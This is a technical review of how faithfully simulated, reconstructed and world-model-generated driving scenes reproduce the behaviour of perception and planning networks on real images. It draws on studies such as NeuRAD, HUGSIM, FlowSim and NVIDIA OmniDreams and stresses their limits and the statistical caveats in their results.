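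The rank correlations between output agreement and evidence distance were also weak. A correlation of −1 would mean that better agreement between outputs always went with closer evidence. The correlations were −0.14 for drivable road, −0.09 for lane lines and +0.22 for steering, where better agreement went with slightly larger shifts in the evidence. On 60 further pairs from two drives that the generators had not trained on, they were −0.05, −0.02 and −0.07. Internal features predicted evidence distance no better, with correlations of at most 0.20 in size. The one exception was a correlation of −0.41 between SSIM and evidence distance for drivable road on the further pairs, where images that looked more alike did tend to preserve the evidence.

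Nine of the ten generators were also trained to preserve the networks' outputs, evidence, or evidence by object class. The tenth, the baseline, was trained only to reproduce the Virtual KITTI images. None of the nine preserved evidence significantly better than the baseline, though with 96 pairs the study could have missed a small improvement. An earlier conference paper by the same group reported a gain, but the researchers had adjusted a few of the generator's settings instead of retraining all its weights.

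The three generators trained with guidance from the steering network produced very poor images. One of them nevertheless had the best output agreement of all ten generators on both YOLOP tasks:

| Generator | MAE | SSIM | Steering agreement | Drivable-road agreement | Lane-line agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.092 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Guided by steering evidence | 0.288 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
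| Guided by drivable-road evidence | 0.108 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Guided by lane-line evidence | 0.097 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.12 |

A developer choosing by MAE or SSIM would reject the second generator, while one choosing by drivable-road agreement would pick it. Neither choice is clearly right. An overlap of 0.58 is still poor, and a network may mark the same broad area in a badly distorted image because the road is usually at the bottom.

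### Limits of the evidence comparison

The agreement scores in the table are low for every generator. The study illustrates its point with a lane-line pair that scored 0.20, which is high only compared with the average of 0.12. Its "faithful" cases are the better results of weak generators, so the findings may not apply to a renderer that nearly always preserves the output. MAE and SSIM compare the synthetic image with the Virtual KITTI rendering rather than the photograph, so an image could score well on both and still look like a video game.

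The 96 pairs come from only three drives, and 54 of them come from one drive. The 60 additional pairs come from two more drives in the same dataset, so they don't show what would happen in another city or with another camera.

The evidence maps are uncertain too. The researchers repeated the analysis with a simpler method, based on how strongly each pixel influences the output. The evidence distances from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.87 for drivable road, but only 0.13 for steering and 0.11 for lane lines. Output agreement had little connection to evidence under either method, but for steering and lane lines, the pairs that had shifted mostly differed between the two methods. The maps also partly reflect the image rather than what the network has learned. When the researchers replaced all the steering network's weights with random ones, its maps still had a rank correlation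 of 0.56 with the originals.

The test with the planted patch helps show how large the DFF values are. The average DFF for steering between photographs and the baseline generator's images was 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. That is almost the same as the distance between the original network and the copy that correctly used the road, and about half the distance between the original and the copy that read the patch. The comparison is loose, because one experiment changed the images and the other changed the network, but it suggests that a typical shift in the main experiment was less serious than a switch from the road to an irrelevant patch. In the study, DFF is a way to pick out suspicious pairs for engineers to inspect, and a low value is not taken to establish safety.

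### Image-quality metrics and translated images

Developers often try to narrow the reality gap with networks that make simulator images look real. To choose between these networks, they need a metric that predicts how the driving software will behave. In *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation*, Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024) tested 13 metrics on two tasks. The first was vehicle detection by the network YOLOv3, using about 1,000 image pairs from KITTI and Virtual KITTI. The second was lane keeping by DAVE-2, a network that turns a camera image into a steering angle. For the second task, they matched 197 simulated frames by hand with photographs from a 1:16 scale car on an 11-metre indoor track.

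Lambertenghi and Stocco used two kinds of image translator. Pix2pix learns from photographs paired with maps of the objects in them. CycleGAN learns from unpaired images to turn simulated images into realistic ones and back, and training penalizes it when the result differs from the original. They saved each translator early, midway and late in training, which gave six versions per task.

For vehicle detection, only the fully trained CycleGAN made prediction errors statistically indistinguishable from those on real images. For lane keeping, the two later versions of CycleGAN and the middle version of pix2pix did so. A translator that is good enough for lane keeping may therefore not be good enough for vehicle detection, possibly because the indoor track contains little besides a road with lines on it.

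How well the metrics predicted errors also depended on the task. If PSNR, which compares each image with the photograph pixel by pixel, is useful, images with a higher PSNR should lead to smaller prediction errors, giving a negative correlation. For lane keeping on CycleGAN images, the correlations were between −0.33 and −0.45. For vehicle detection on pix2pix images, they were between +0.30 and +0.35, so images closer to the photographs tended to lead to larger errors. Metrics that score a whole set of images sometimes did better. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of two image collections, had a correlation of 0.86 with errors in the lane-keeping network's confidence, but only 0.21 for vehicle detection. These figures rest on very few data points, since there were only six translators per task.

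Lambertenghi and Stocco then built a metric for each task. They retrained a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to a class, on the classes relevant to the task, and used it to check whether the translated image still had the right objects in the right places. When they counted all the classes, the metric's correlation with prediction error was between −0.09 and 0.26. Counting only vehicles raised it to between 0.15 and 0.57 for detection, and counting only the road raised it to between 0.31 and 0.44 for lane keeping.

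This is an improvement over pixel comparisons, but the lowest value, 0.15, is for the fully trained CycleGAN, the only translator that had closed the gap for vehicle detection. A developer would want to use that translator, but the metric explains about 2% of the variation in error for its images. One plausible reason is that a good translator rarely erases or moves a car, so the remaining errors come from differences too subtle for a segmentation network to detect.

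### Why images that improve training may still be poor tests

In *NeuralSRender*, translating CARLA frames made them better training data for segmentation as well as detection. The average overlap between predicted and true areas in segmentation rose from 32.4% to 40.8%. The researchers trained a new network on each set of images and tested every network on photographs. A validity study would instead check whether one frozen network makes the same errors on a translated frame as on a photograph of the same scene, but CARLA's towns are invented, so no such photographs exist.

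Training and testing also tolerate different faults. In training, a translator that garbles one car in a hundred does little harm, because the network learns from the other 99. In a test, the result depends on the particular image. If a simulated scene contains a dark car, barely visible at dusk, the translator might draw it with crisp edges and shining paint. The image may be an excellent training example, but as a test it produces false confidence, because the translator has removed the difficulty that the tester put there. The study shows examples of such changes in simpler versions of its generator, including the rear of a car that became its front and distorted road markings.

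Even usefulness for training depends on the task. Frames generated from depth alone gave a worse detector than raw CARLA frames, but raised the segmentation score to 37.4%. More realistic images can also be less accurate. Three AI models rated the realism of four methods on CARLA scenes, ranking the full generator first and the competing DiffusionRenderer last. But DiffusionRenderer matched the original scene's geometry slightly better, with a depth error of 0.030 compared with 0.032 for the full generator.

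### Pairs of lidar scans

For lidar, a tester can compare real and simulated scans beam by beam, checking whether a pulse came back in each direction and from what distance. Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Zero Domain Gap*, rebuilt real traffic scenes as digital copies, simulated the lidar in them, and compared the driving software's behaviour on real and simulated scans. They then changed individual parts of the simulation to see which affected perception, prediction and planning. They found that it was important to model motion during the scan, the reflectance of materials, and the exact shape of other road users.

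A rotating lidar that completes ten turns a second scans its surroundings once per turn. If the distance to an oncoming car closes at 30 metres per second, the car comes 3 metres closer during one turn, so its position in the scan depends on when the beam reached it. A simulator that calculates all the points for a single instant leaves out the effect of this motion, although its scans may look realistic to a person.

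### Searching recordings for a simulated failure

Paired images require someone to rebuild a real scene in the simulator. In *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021) proposed finding real scenes that match a simulated one instead. When a network fails in simulation, the tester describes the situation as a Scenic program, searches labelled recordings for real scenes that fit it, and runs the network on those. If the network fails there too, the renderer probably did not cause the simulated failure.

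A recorded scene matches if the program could have generated it. The program for the stopped car places it 20 to 50 metres ahead and at most a metre to either side. A recording with a car 32 metres ahead and 0.4 metres to the left fits, even if the street contains other cars that are not in the program. The algorithm tries the possible assignments of recorded objects to objects in the program. For each assignment, it passes the conditions to a constraint solver one feature at a time and stops at the first contradiction. If the program uses a random quantity that the labels lack, such as a point on the kerb from which it places two cars, the solver checks whether any value would fit.

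Kim and colleagues tested the method on 700 images from nuScenes, a labelled dataset recorded in Boston, and compared its results with those of three people. The table shows how many images all three people selected.

| Scenario | Three people | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in a junction, facing the car or crossing its path | 42 | 58 |
| Two vehicles crossing the car's path at a junction | 5 | 7 |
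| The recording car driving against the traffic | 0 | 2 |
| Two vehicles in each direction on a two-lane road | 2 | 2 |
| A vehicle cutting in from the right | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm found every image the people had agreed on. Of its 20 additional images, 12 were correct matches the people had missed. The other eight were wrong because of errors in the labels, such as a pedestrian who was standing on the pavement but was labelled as being in the junction. Searching took 7 to 40 minutes per scenario.

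The method can search only for labelled features, which in this experiment were each object's position, heading and type. A search for the stopped car at dusk would therefore also return cars at noon. Labels for a single moment do not show whether a car is moving either. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extends the search to video, so that a program can require one car to stand still while another changes lane to avoid it. The algorithm turns the behaviour that the program specifies for each object into a state machine, a list of states with rules for moving between them. It then checks whether that machine could have produced the labelled behaviour over a chosen number of time steps.

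On 20 clips of 20 seconds each, the algorithm gave the right answer for 16. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which were given the videos themselves, were right on 12 and 9. Much stronger models have since replaced both. The algorithm's four errors again came from faulty labels. In one clip, the labels showed a car switching from a left turn to a right turn. The search also becomes slow when a program describes many objects. With eight objects, there are up to 40,320 possible assignments, and the search exceeded its ten-second limit.

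Both experiments tested only the retrieval. Neither ran the network on recordings that matched a simulated failure, so it remains unknown how often simulated failures recur in real scenes. Such a test would be hard to interpret with few matches. If a network handles all seven of the retrieved junction scenes correctly, its real failure rate in such scenes could still be as high as 35% at 95% confidence, and the tester could not dismiss the simulated failure as a false alarm. If the retrieval finds no matches, the developer learns which scenes to record next.

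### How much fidelity a test needs

Nobody can state one level of fidelity that is sufficient for all tests, but a developer can work out what a particular test requires. Suppose F(x) is the network's confidence that a car is present and c is the pass mark. The verdict on the rendering also holds for the photograph if

|F(x_r) − F(x_s)| < |F(x_s) − c|

At the NIST pass mark of 0.75, the difference must be less than 0.05 in the dusk-like scene and less than 0.20 in a clear scene with a confidence of 0.95.

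Paired images show how much the network's confidence usually changes between a real image and its synthetic counterpart. If the change stays below 0.10 in 95% of pairs, the developer can require a confidence of 0.85 on rendered images. A scene that passes in simulation but fails on the road must then belong to the other 5%, provided that the pairs resemble the test scenes. The figure applies only to one network and one renderer, and the developer has to measure it again after retraining because the new network may respond to different details.

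How faithful a rendering must be depends just as much on what the developer wants to claim. A renderer that exaggerates the effect of fog may still show correctly which of two networks performs better in it, if it exaggerates equally for both. It can also help choose scenes to try on a test track, where a false alarm takes an afternoon to check. To claim fewer than one failure in a million scenes, the developer would need an equally low r, and showing that would take about 3 million independent pairs with no cases of false confidence.

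## Tests on scenes reconstructed from recorded drives

Neural reconstruction fits a three-dimensional model of the street to the data from one drive, which avoids most of the manual work that went into Virtual KITTI. Each frame rendered along the recorded path has a real photograph to compare it with. A developer can also edit the scene, for example by stopping a car in the lane ahead, and run a closed-loop test in it. There are no photographs of the edited scene, so its fidelity is much harder to check.

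### How the renderer calculates a pixel

A reconstruction program starts with camera images, the camera's position and direction for each image, and usually lidar points. One kind of model, a neural radiance field, is a network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and outputs a colour and a density. To calculate a pixel, the renderer follows a ray from the camera, queries the network at points along it, and adds up their colours:

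C = Σ wᵢcᵢ, where wᵢ = αᵢ · (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αᵢ₋₁)

Here cᵢ is the colour of point i and αᵢ is its opacity, from 0 to 1. The product in brackets is the share of light that passes through the points in front of point i.

Suppose a ray meets the blurred edge of a dark car at 30 metres, with opacity 0.6 and brightness 0.2, and then a pale wall at 50 metres, with opacity 0.9 and brightness 0.8. The car's weight is 0.6. The wall's weight is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, because the car's edge lets through only 0.4 of the light from behind it. The pixel's brightness is therefore 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.36 × 0.8, or about 0.41. During training, the program compares the calculated pixel values with the photographs and adjusts the network to reduce the difference.

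The same weights produce a simulated lidar distance, Σ wᵢtᵢ, where tᵢ is the distance to point i. In this example it is 0.6 × 30 + 0.36 × 50 = 36 metres, where there is no surface. *UniSim* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used a training term that concentrates the weights near surfaces, which should reduce such errors. Lidar also helps during training, because the cameras on a car driving straight ahead capture most surfaces from only a few angles. According to *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025), earlier research found that measured depths significantly improve reconstructions of streets.

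Gaussian splatting replaces the network with a long list of coloured, partly transparent blobs. A blob with centre μ, shape matrix Σ and opacity α has this opacity at point x:

G(x) = α · exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

The renderer projects the blobs onto the image, sorts them by distance and blends them with the same weighted sum. A blob with opacity 0.8 at its projected centre has opacity 0.8 × e^(−½), or about 0.49, at a pixel one standard deviation away. If the blob's brightness is 0.2 and the pale wall is behind it, the pixel's brightness is 0.49 × 0.2 + 0.51 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.47. The renderer can run in real time because it doesn't need to query a network at many points on every ray.

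### Moving, removing and inserting cars

Most systems use boxes to separate moving cars from the street. A person or a detector supplies a box for each car, with its position and heading at each moment. The program fits one model to the contents of each box, in coordinates that move with the car, and another to the static background. The tester can then remove a car by leaving out its model, move it by changing the position of its box, or add one by inserting a box with a model from another recording. The tester can also take the test car off its recorded path by having the renderer start its rays from a new camera position.

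These edits reveal surfaces that the camera never recorded. If a parked car hid the same patch of road throughout the drive, the program has to invent that patch when the tester removes the car. Yang and colleagues trained a network to fill in unseen regions. They also completed each car's shape by assuming that its left and right sides match and by using what the program had learned from other cars.

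Some methods separate moving from static content without bounding boxes. This saves labelling, but Tonderski, Lindström and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *NeuRAD* that testers cannot change how one car behaves when a single model represents everything that moves.

### What each system added

UniSim, from the self-driving company Waabi and the University of Toronto, turns a single recorded drive into a closed-loop test with camera images and lidar scans. Yang and colleagues evaluated it on PandaSet, a set of eight-second drives in San Francisco. They scored the detector BEVFormer by mean average precision, which is out of 100 and falls with both missed and false detections. After training on real images, the detector scored 40.9 on real images, 40.2 on rendered ones, and 37.0 on images rendered from 2 metres to one side of the camera's recorded path.

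A whole driving system was more sensitive to the rendering. Its plans from real and rendered images of the same scenes differed by 6.09, presumably metres, at five seconds ahead. Yang and colleagues also showed the system responding to an oncoming car and to a car cutting in, but there are no real drives to compare those tests with.

NeuRAD added more detailed models of the sensors. Many cameras record an image row by row, so a fast car moves between the first row and the last. NeuRAD accounts for this by giving each ray its own time and starting point. It also learns which lidar pulses never return, for example because they hit glass or a wet road. Tonderski and colleagues compared it with their own version of UniSim using the Fréchet inception distance, where lower is better. On the recorded path, NeuRAD scored 25.0 and UniSim 41.7. With the camera 3 metres to one side, the scores were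 93.9 and 102.0, so most of NeuRAD's advantage had disappeared. *DyRAD* (2026) extended reconstruction to radar. It represents the scene as static and moving point reflectors, and separately models how the sensor spreads each echo.

In *Neural Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Tonderski describes using the renderer NeuRAD to turn recordings of ordinary drives into dangerous scenarios. The tester adds a stationary, oncoming or crossing vehicle, in scenarios inspired by the European crash-test programme Euro NCAP. A driving network plans a path from the rendered images, a controller turns the plan into steering and acceleration, and a simple vehicle model calculates the next camera position. Leading research systems crashed often in these scenes. Some crashes may be false alarms, since the renderer is least reliable when the car swerves.

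*HUGSIM* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses Gaussian splatting and runs in real time. The team noticed that lane markings could look right from the recorded path but bend when the camera moved sideways, because the Gaussian blobs representing the ground were at the wrong heights. They therefore required neighbouring ground blobs to have nearly equal heights, while allowing the road to slope over longer distances. They also reconstructed more than 100 cars from photographs taken all the way round them, so that inserted cars look realistic from any side.

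HUGSIM can make an inserted car attack the test car. It predicts the test car's path and generates physically possible paths for the attacker. It then picks a path that comes close to the test car while avoiding other vehicles. The choice does not depend on whether the test car could still escape, so some collisions may be unavoidable.

NVIDIA's AlpaSim program coordinates such a loop. It tracks the positions in the scene, and a separate renderer produces the images. In *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, that renderer is a video generator.

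### Detectors on real and rendered views

In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks trained on real images respond the same way to images rendered by NeuRAD. They used three object detectors and MapTRv2, a network that maps lane dividers, road edges and crossings. For the detectors, they used 111 daytime scenes without heavy rain from nuScenes. They kept the test photographs out of the reconstruction, then rendered the same views. Besides precision, they measured agreement, which compares a network's detections on the real and rendered versions of a scene and equals 100 if the detections are identical.

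| Network | Precision on real images | Precision on rendered images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 46.3 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 55.4 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 76.6 |
| MapTRv2, on new streets | 26.6 | 23.2 | 67.1 |

PETR and BEVFormer perform almost equally well on real images, but BEVFormer looks much better on rendered ones. Rendered images can therefore mislead even a developer who only wants to choose between networks. The lower scores came mainly from missed and false detections, which are the errors a perception test is meant to find. BEVFormer also lost much more precision here than in the UniSim study. The nuScenes cameras have fairly low resolution, and scenes are harder to reconstruct from their images, so a gap measured on one set of cameras does not carry over to another.

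Lindström and colleagues then trained the networks further with some rendered images. FCOS3D's precision on rendered images rose from 13.5 to 23.5 and PETR's from 20.2 to 29.3. They reported that performance on real images fell little or not at all, but PETR's precision there fell from 38.6 to 35.1. The extra training also changes the system under test, so results for the retrained network are not evidence about the original, and a developer who uses this method has to put the retrained network in the car.

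More recently, Wu, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues (2026), in *FlowSim*, tested images from SplatAD, a Gaussian-splatting renderer, on UniAD, a driving network that combines the current images with information from earlier ones. They used 3,858 frames from nuScenes. When only the current images were rendered, UniAD's planned path over the next three seconds differed by an average of 0.31 metres from its plan on real images. When the earlier images were rendered too, the difference was 0.61 metres. The average error in the positions of detected objects, also measured against UniAD's output on real images, rose from 1.86 to 4.65 metres. A closed-loop test uses rendered images throughout, so the larger figures are the relevant ones, though they apply only to the recorded path.

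### When the test car leaves the recorded path

Lindström and colleagues also moved the cameras sideways, using networks they had retrained on artificially degraded images. After allowing for the shift, the agreement between BEVFormer's detections on the rendered and real images was 77.4 on the recorded path, 68.3 at 1 metre and 59.5 at 2 metres. For FCOS3D, agreement fell from 61.6 to 39.7. A lane change usually moves a car more than 3 metres sideways, and a hard swerve around the stopped car may too.

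Some of this loss comes from the change in viewpoint rather than from the renderer. From 2 metres to the left, a different vehicle may hide part of the road, and a network may do worse even on real photographs taken there. When Lindström and colleagues rotated the cameras instead, MapTRv2's precision fell from 24.6 to 5.2 at 90 degrees, although the images did not look noticeably worse. After they added rotated views to its training data, it scored 17.3, so much of the original loss came from the lack of such views in training. Separating the effects of viewpoint and renderer for the sideways shifts would require a second drive along the shifted path.

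### Repeating a real drive in a reconstructed street

In *Cam2Sim*, Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a car drives the same way in a reconstruction as on the road, which the studies of detectors do not show. They used a 450-metre residential street in Munich. Their program builds a CARLA scene from the road layout in OpenStreetMap and the parked cars it finds in the recording, whose positions a person can correct. CARLA calculates how the car moves, while a Gaussian-splatting model trained on the recording supplies the camera images.

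The system under test was the steering network DAVE-2, and a separate controller held the speed at 20 km/h. The car drove the street three times in reality, three times with the reconstructed images and three times with CARLA's ordinary images.

| Measure | Real street | Reconstructed images | CARLA images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Share of route completed | 100% | 100% | 20–23% |
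| Fréchet distance from real path | 0 m | 2.22 m | – |
| Path points outside the driving corridor | 0% | 67.3% | – |
| Average steering jitter | 1.167 rad/s | 0.867 rad/s | – |

The Fréchet distance is roughly the largest separation between two paths when one follows both from start to finish. With CARLA's own images, the car left the road twice and crashed once. All three failures were false alarms, and none occurred with the reconstructed images. This is useful evidence for reconstruction, but the comparison may overstate its advantage because the CARLA scene lacked roadside elements such as buildings. Jannussi and colleagues plan to add them.

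The simulated drives also matched the real ones fairly loosely. About two thirds of the simulated path lay outside the corridor, by an average of 0.49 metres, which matters on a street narrowed by parked cars. The simulated steering was smoother than the real steering, so a developer could underestimate how unsteadily the real car drives.

The experiment could not show whether the reconstruction hides failures, because the real car never failed. Testing this would require repeating drives in which DAVE-2 left the road or hit something. Three successful runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63% at 95% confidence. The tested scene contained only parked cars, and reconstructing moving objects remains future work.

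### Simulating features instead of images

Wu and colleagues questioned whether a closed-loop test needs images at all. A driving network first turns camera images into features, an internal list or grid of numbers, and its later layers use these to detect objects and plan a path. FlowSim predicts the features directly:

Ẑₜ = f(Zₜ₋₁, Aₜ, Mₜ, eₜ)

Zₜ₋₁ contains the earlier features, Aₜ describes the other road users, Mₜ is the map and eₜ is the test car's movement. The researchers trained f to reproduce the features that the frozen network computes from real images. For UniAD, whose features form a top-down grid, FlowSim shifts the old grid to match the car's movement and then predicts what else has changed. The later layers run unchanged on the result.

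FlowSim takes 0.04 to 0.06 seconds per step. When it predicted four seconds ahead from real features, UniAD's planned path changed by an average of 0.66 metres, slightly more than the 0.61 metres for fully rendered images. The positions of detected objects differed from the real output by 2.18 metres with FlowSim, compared with 4.65 metres for rendered images. Part of this advantage comes from FlowSim receiving the position of every road user as an input, whereas UniAD has to find them in a rendered image.

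FlowSim can test how the later layers detect objects and plan, but it cannot discover a new weakness in how the network processes images, because it never runs that part of the network. It describes a car only by position, heading, size and velocity, so any information about colour, dirt or light has to come from the earlier features. In an ordinary test of the car stopped at dusk, the network might miss the car because it is dark and the light is poor. But if the network usually detects a car at 40 metres, FlowSim will probably produce features in which the car is present, even in a scene where the real network would miss it.

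Wu and colleagues acknowledge that each driving network needs its own simulator. In their 5.5-second closed-loop test, a car that had stopped at a red light in the recording kept driving instead. The predicted scene remained coherent, but there was no real drive to compare it with.

### Weather, light and events that nobody recorded

A reconstruction mostly keeps the weather and light of the original drive. Lindström and colleagues left out scenes at night and in heavy rain because no neural renderer for driving data could handle lens flare and water spray. Tonderski and colleagues warned that many of NeuRAD's assumptions fail in heavy rain or snow. Yang and colleagues left control of weather and lighting to future work.

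*DriveEnv-NeRF* (2024) describes a partial remedy called an appearance embedding, a short list of numbers that the program learns for each training image. Changing these numbers can change the lighting of the rendered scene. However, the model can learn only from the lighting in its training images, so a model trained on a single afternoon's drive has no examples of dusk to learn from. HUGSIM uses a simpler correction for camera exposure, which multiplies the colours by a matrix and adds a constant. This can darken a picture but cannot lengthen a shadow or switch on headlights.

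Inserted cars cause a related problem. In HUGSIM, Zhou and colleagues gave them a soft shadow directly underneath, as if the sun were overhead. With the sun 10 degrees above the horizon, a car 1.5 metres high casts a shadow about 8.5 metres long. If a tester puts a HUGSIM car into a recording from a sunny evening, its shadow therefore does not match the others in the scene, and a network may react to the difference.

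NeuRAD also treats every road user as a rigid object, which suits cars but not pedestrians, whose arms and legs move. A failure in a pedestrian detection test may therefore come from a badly reconstructed person rather than from the network.

Rare events are missing simply because too few drives were recorded. If a deer stands in the road on one drive in 100,000, a library of 10,000 drives has about a 90% chance of containing no such scene. A tester can insert a deer, but only if someone has thought of it, captured a suitable model and decided how it should move.

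## Tests in video generated by world models

A world model can generate video of a deer in the road even if the developer has no recording of one. Unlike a reconstruction, it does not need a recorded drive along the same street, because it produces the whole video from patterns it learned in training. But the developer then has no photographs to check the video against, and cannot be sure that it shows the scene described.

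### How the model generates the next frames

OmniDreams, like many other driving world models, is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into video. For training, NVIDIA compressed real driving video into lists of numbers and mixed them with noise. If x is one of these numbers, ε is the noise and t is the share of noise, the mixture is

xₜ = (1 − t)·x + t·ε

The network receives the mixture xₜ and learns to predict v = ε − x, the noise minus the video. A correct prediction recovers the video, because x = xₜ − t·v. For example, if x = 0.2, ε = 1 and t = 0.75, the mixture and v are both 0.8, so x = 0.8 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.2. To generate new video, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in a few steps (two for OmniDreams). Many videos would fit the same inputs, and the starting noise affects which one the model produces.

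The text prompt, the schematic drawing of lanes and boxes, and a first image that sets the appearance of the street steer this process. The driving command affects the generated image by changing the drawing. If the driving system moves the car half a metre to the left, the simulator redraws the lanes and boxes from the new position, and the model generates a matching image. Some other world models take the planned path directly as a list of positions.

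The model also uses its own recent output. The single-camera version of OmniDreams uses the last 24 frames, or 0.8 seconds, and the first image. A pothole that a van hides for two seconds may look different when it reappears, because it is no longer in the recent frames and the drawing does not include potholes. The four-camera version generates 16 frames at a time, and the AlpaSim simulator keeps the car on its planned path until the next batch starts. The driving system can therefore respond to new images only every 0.53 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 7.4 metres.

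Errors in one batch of frames carry over into the next. NVIDIA reduced this problem by making the model continue from its own output during training, instead of from real frames. It measured the remaining error with the Fréchet video distance (FVD), which compares the statistics of generated and real videos and is lower when they are more alike. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* reports that the FVD in 20-second runs was 95.5 for the first five seconds and 268.4 for the last five. Before the final stage of training, the FVD for the last five seconds was 409.2.

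### What Waymo claims and what NVIDIA measured

In February 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo announced the Waymo World Model. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned to generate interactive environments from a very large and varied set of videos, and trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. A tester can change how the car drives, where the roads and other road users are, or the text description of the scene. The model can also convert a dashcam video into what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. Waymo showed generated scenes of a tornado, an elephant and a flooded street with floating furniture, and said the model stays realistic on routes where reconstructions break down.

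The announcement contains examples but no measurements, and The Decoder's news report *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* pointed out that Waymo had shared no benchmark results or independent evaluations. The lidar data would be especially hard to check. Ordinary video shows what an elephant looks like but not how laser pulses return from its skin, so the model has to infer the returns from those of other objects. If Waymo's cars have never scanned an elephant, the company has no real scan to compare with the generated one.

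NVIDIA published much more about OmniDreams in June 2026, including the code and the model. The company ran existing detectors on generated video and checked whether they found the cars and lane lines specified in the drawing. The lane detector had an F1 score of 0.828, and the vehicle detector had an average precision of 0.400 out of 1, with some tolerance for errors in distance. NVIDIA used these figures to compare stages of training and gave no score for the real clips alongside them, so they do not show how much of the error came from the detectors. The figures are also for a slower version of the model. With a faster image decoder of the kind NVIDIA uses for real-time simulation, average precision fell to 0.376.

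NVIDIA's strongest claim is that OmniDreams is a faithful proxy for the real world for comparing driving systems. The company ran four systems through 501 scenes for 20 seconds each, once with images from OmniDreams and once with images from its reconstruction software, NuRec. Ranking the systems by collisions and departures from the road gave the same order both times. The test used no real car, so the claim depends on NuRec being a good substitute for real driving. NVIDIA argued that NuRec is, because the company counted incidents only while the simulated car was within 4 metres of the recorded path. Lindström and colleagues, using a different reconstruction, found that detectors' results on reconstructed images already agreed much less with their results on real images at 2 metres from the recorded path.

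The choice of systems also made the order easy to reproduce. Three of the four systems were the same driving network, Alpamayo 1.5, with one, two and four cameras. NVIDIA had built the fourth from OmniDreams. The result does not show that OmniDreams could rank two similar versions of one system, as a developer needs to after a software update.

NuRec's FVD rose sharply further from the recorded path, while OmniDreams' FVD stayed much more stable. This is evidence for using generated video on unusual routes, but FVD measures whether a collection of videos looks real, and a video can look real even when a car is in the wrong place.

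Several companies and research groups have since described similar systems. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes one that supplies images to Xiaomi's driving software, and *ZYT-World* (2026) reports generating four frames per second for seven cameras on two graphics processors. For *WAM-Sim0.1* (2026), 15 experts compared videos of 60 scenes and rated the new model above OmniDreams for fidelity and physics. Expert ratings are weak evidence that the videos are suitable for testing perception, since detectors reacted to differences in the LanEvil++ images that people barely noticed.

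### When the label and the image disagree

A label records only what the developer asked for, and the video generator may not follow the drawing exactly. It can leave out a car, put it in a slightly different place or add one that nobody requested.

Even rare omissions can cause most of the misses a test records. Suppose a detector misses the stopped car in 0.5% of the images that contain it, and the world model leaves the car out of 1% of images. The test then records a miss in about 1.5% of images, and about two thirds of these images contain no car to detect. The developer could use a second detector to discard images without a car, but it would probably also discard some in which the car is hard to see, which would make the test too easy.

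Labels are hardest to obtain for unusual objects. When NVIDIA's researchers edited an animal into the first image, the video often developed visual faults because the drawing showed nothing in that place. They then trained a variant of OmniDreams with some of the moving boxes removed at random, so it learned to continue an object's motion from the images alone. The animal now moved plausibly, but the simulator had no record of its position and so could not register a collision with it. A person or another network would also have to locate the animal in every frame before anyone could score the detector.

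*Point as Skeleton* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in world models that do without boxes and maps. These models give the tester less direct control over individual road users. NVIDIA has also tried a compromise, using OmniDreams to repair blurred or missing parts of a reconstructed image. The geometry and most of the labels still come from a recorded street. The repaired examples look better, but a model that removes false objects could also remove a real one.

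*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which generated scenes go wrong:

- The program that compresses the images replaces something unfamiliar with the nearest thing it knows. The paper's example is a maze that comes back with different walls. On a road, this fault could turn an overturned lorry into an upright one.
- The model ignores the commanded action and shows a plausible future that does not depend on it.
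- The model predicts a physically implausible event, such as a ball that jumps back into play after a point in the video game Pong.

The implausible events were most frequent in situations with little training data, so developers who use a world model to generate rare scenes are likely to encounter them.

### Actions that drivers rarely take

Training data can be sparse for actions as well as for scenes. A world model learns from recordings to estimate p(o′ | o, a), the probability of the next observation o′ after observation o and action a. Most of the recordings show ordinary, competent driving, so they contain many examples of braking behind a stopped car and hardly any of continuing towards it at full speed. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer et al., 2026) calls this the action-coverage gap. The model's predictions are reliable only for combinations of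 scene and action that occurred in training, but the system under test may produce others.

A test in generated video is least reliable when the driving system makes the kind of mistake that the developer wants to find. In the earlier example of a car stopped in its lane at dusk, if the network detects the car at 40 metres, the test car brakes, and the model has learned from many similar approaches. If the network misses it, the test car keeps going, and two seconds later the model has to show a stationary car about 12 metres ahead while the test car is still travelling at 50 km/h. In nearly all recordings at that speed, a car that close would have been moving too. The model might therefore make the stopped car pull away, which would turn a crash into a pass.

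OmniDreams is less prone to this error because the simulator sets each box's position. The stopped car's box stays in place, so AlpaSim can register the collision whatever the video shows. But the training data still contain little that resembles the images of the last few metres, and those images determine whether the network detects the car late or not at all. *HelloWorld* (2026), which describes tests of Alpamayo 1.5 in another world model, calls this a central challenge. The driving network decides from generated images, while the world model continues from its own earlier images along a path that nobody drove.

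Test drivers could record some of the missing actions on a closed track, for example by braking late behind a foam car. But they could cover only a few situations, and a developer cannot know in advance which mistakes a new driving system will make.

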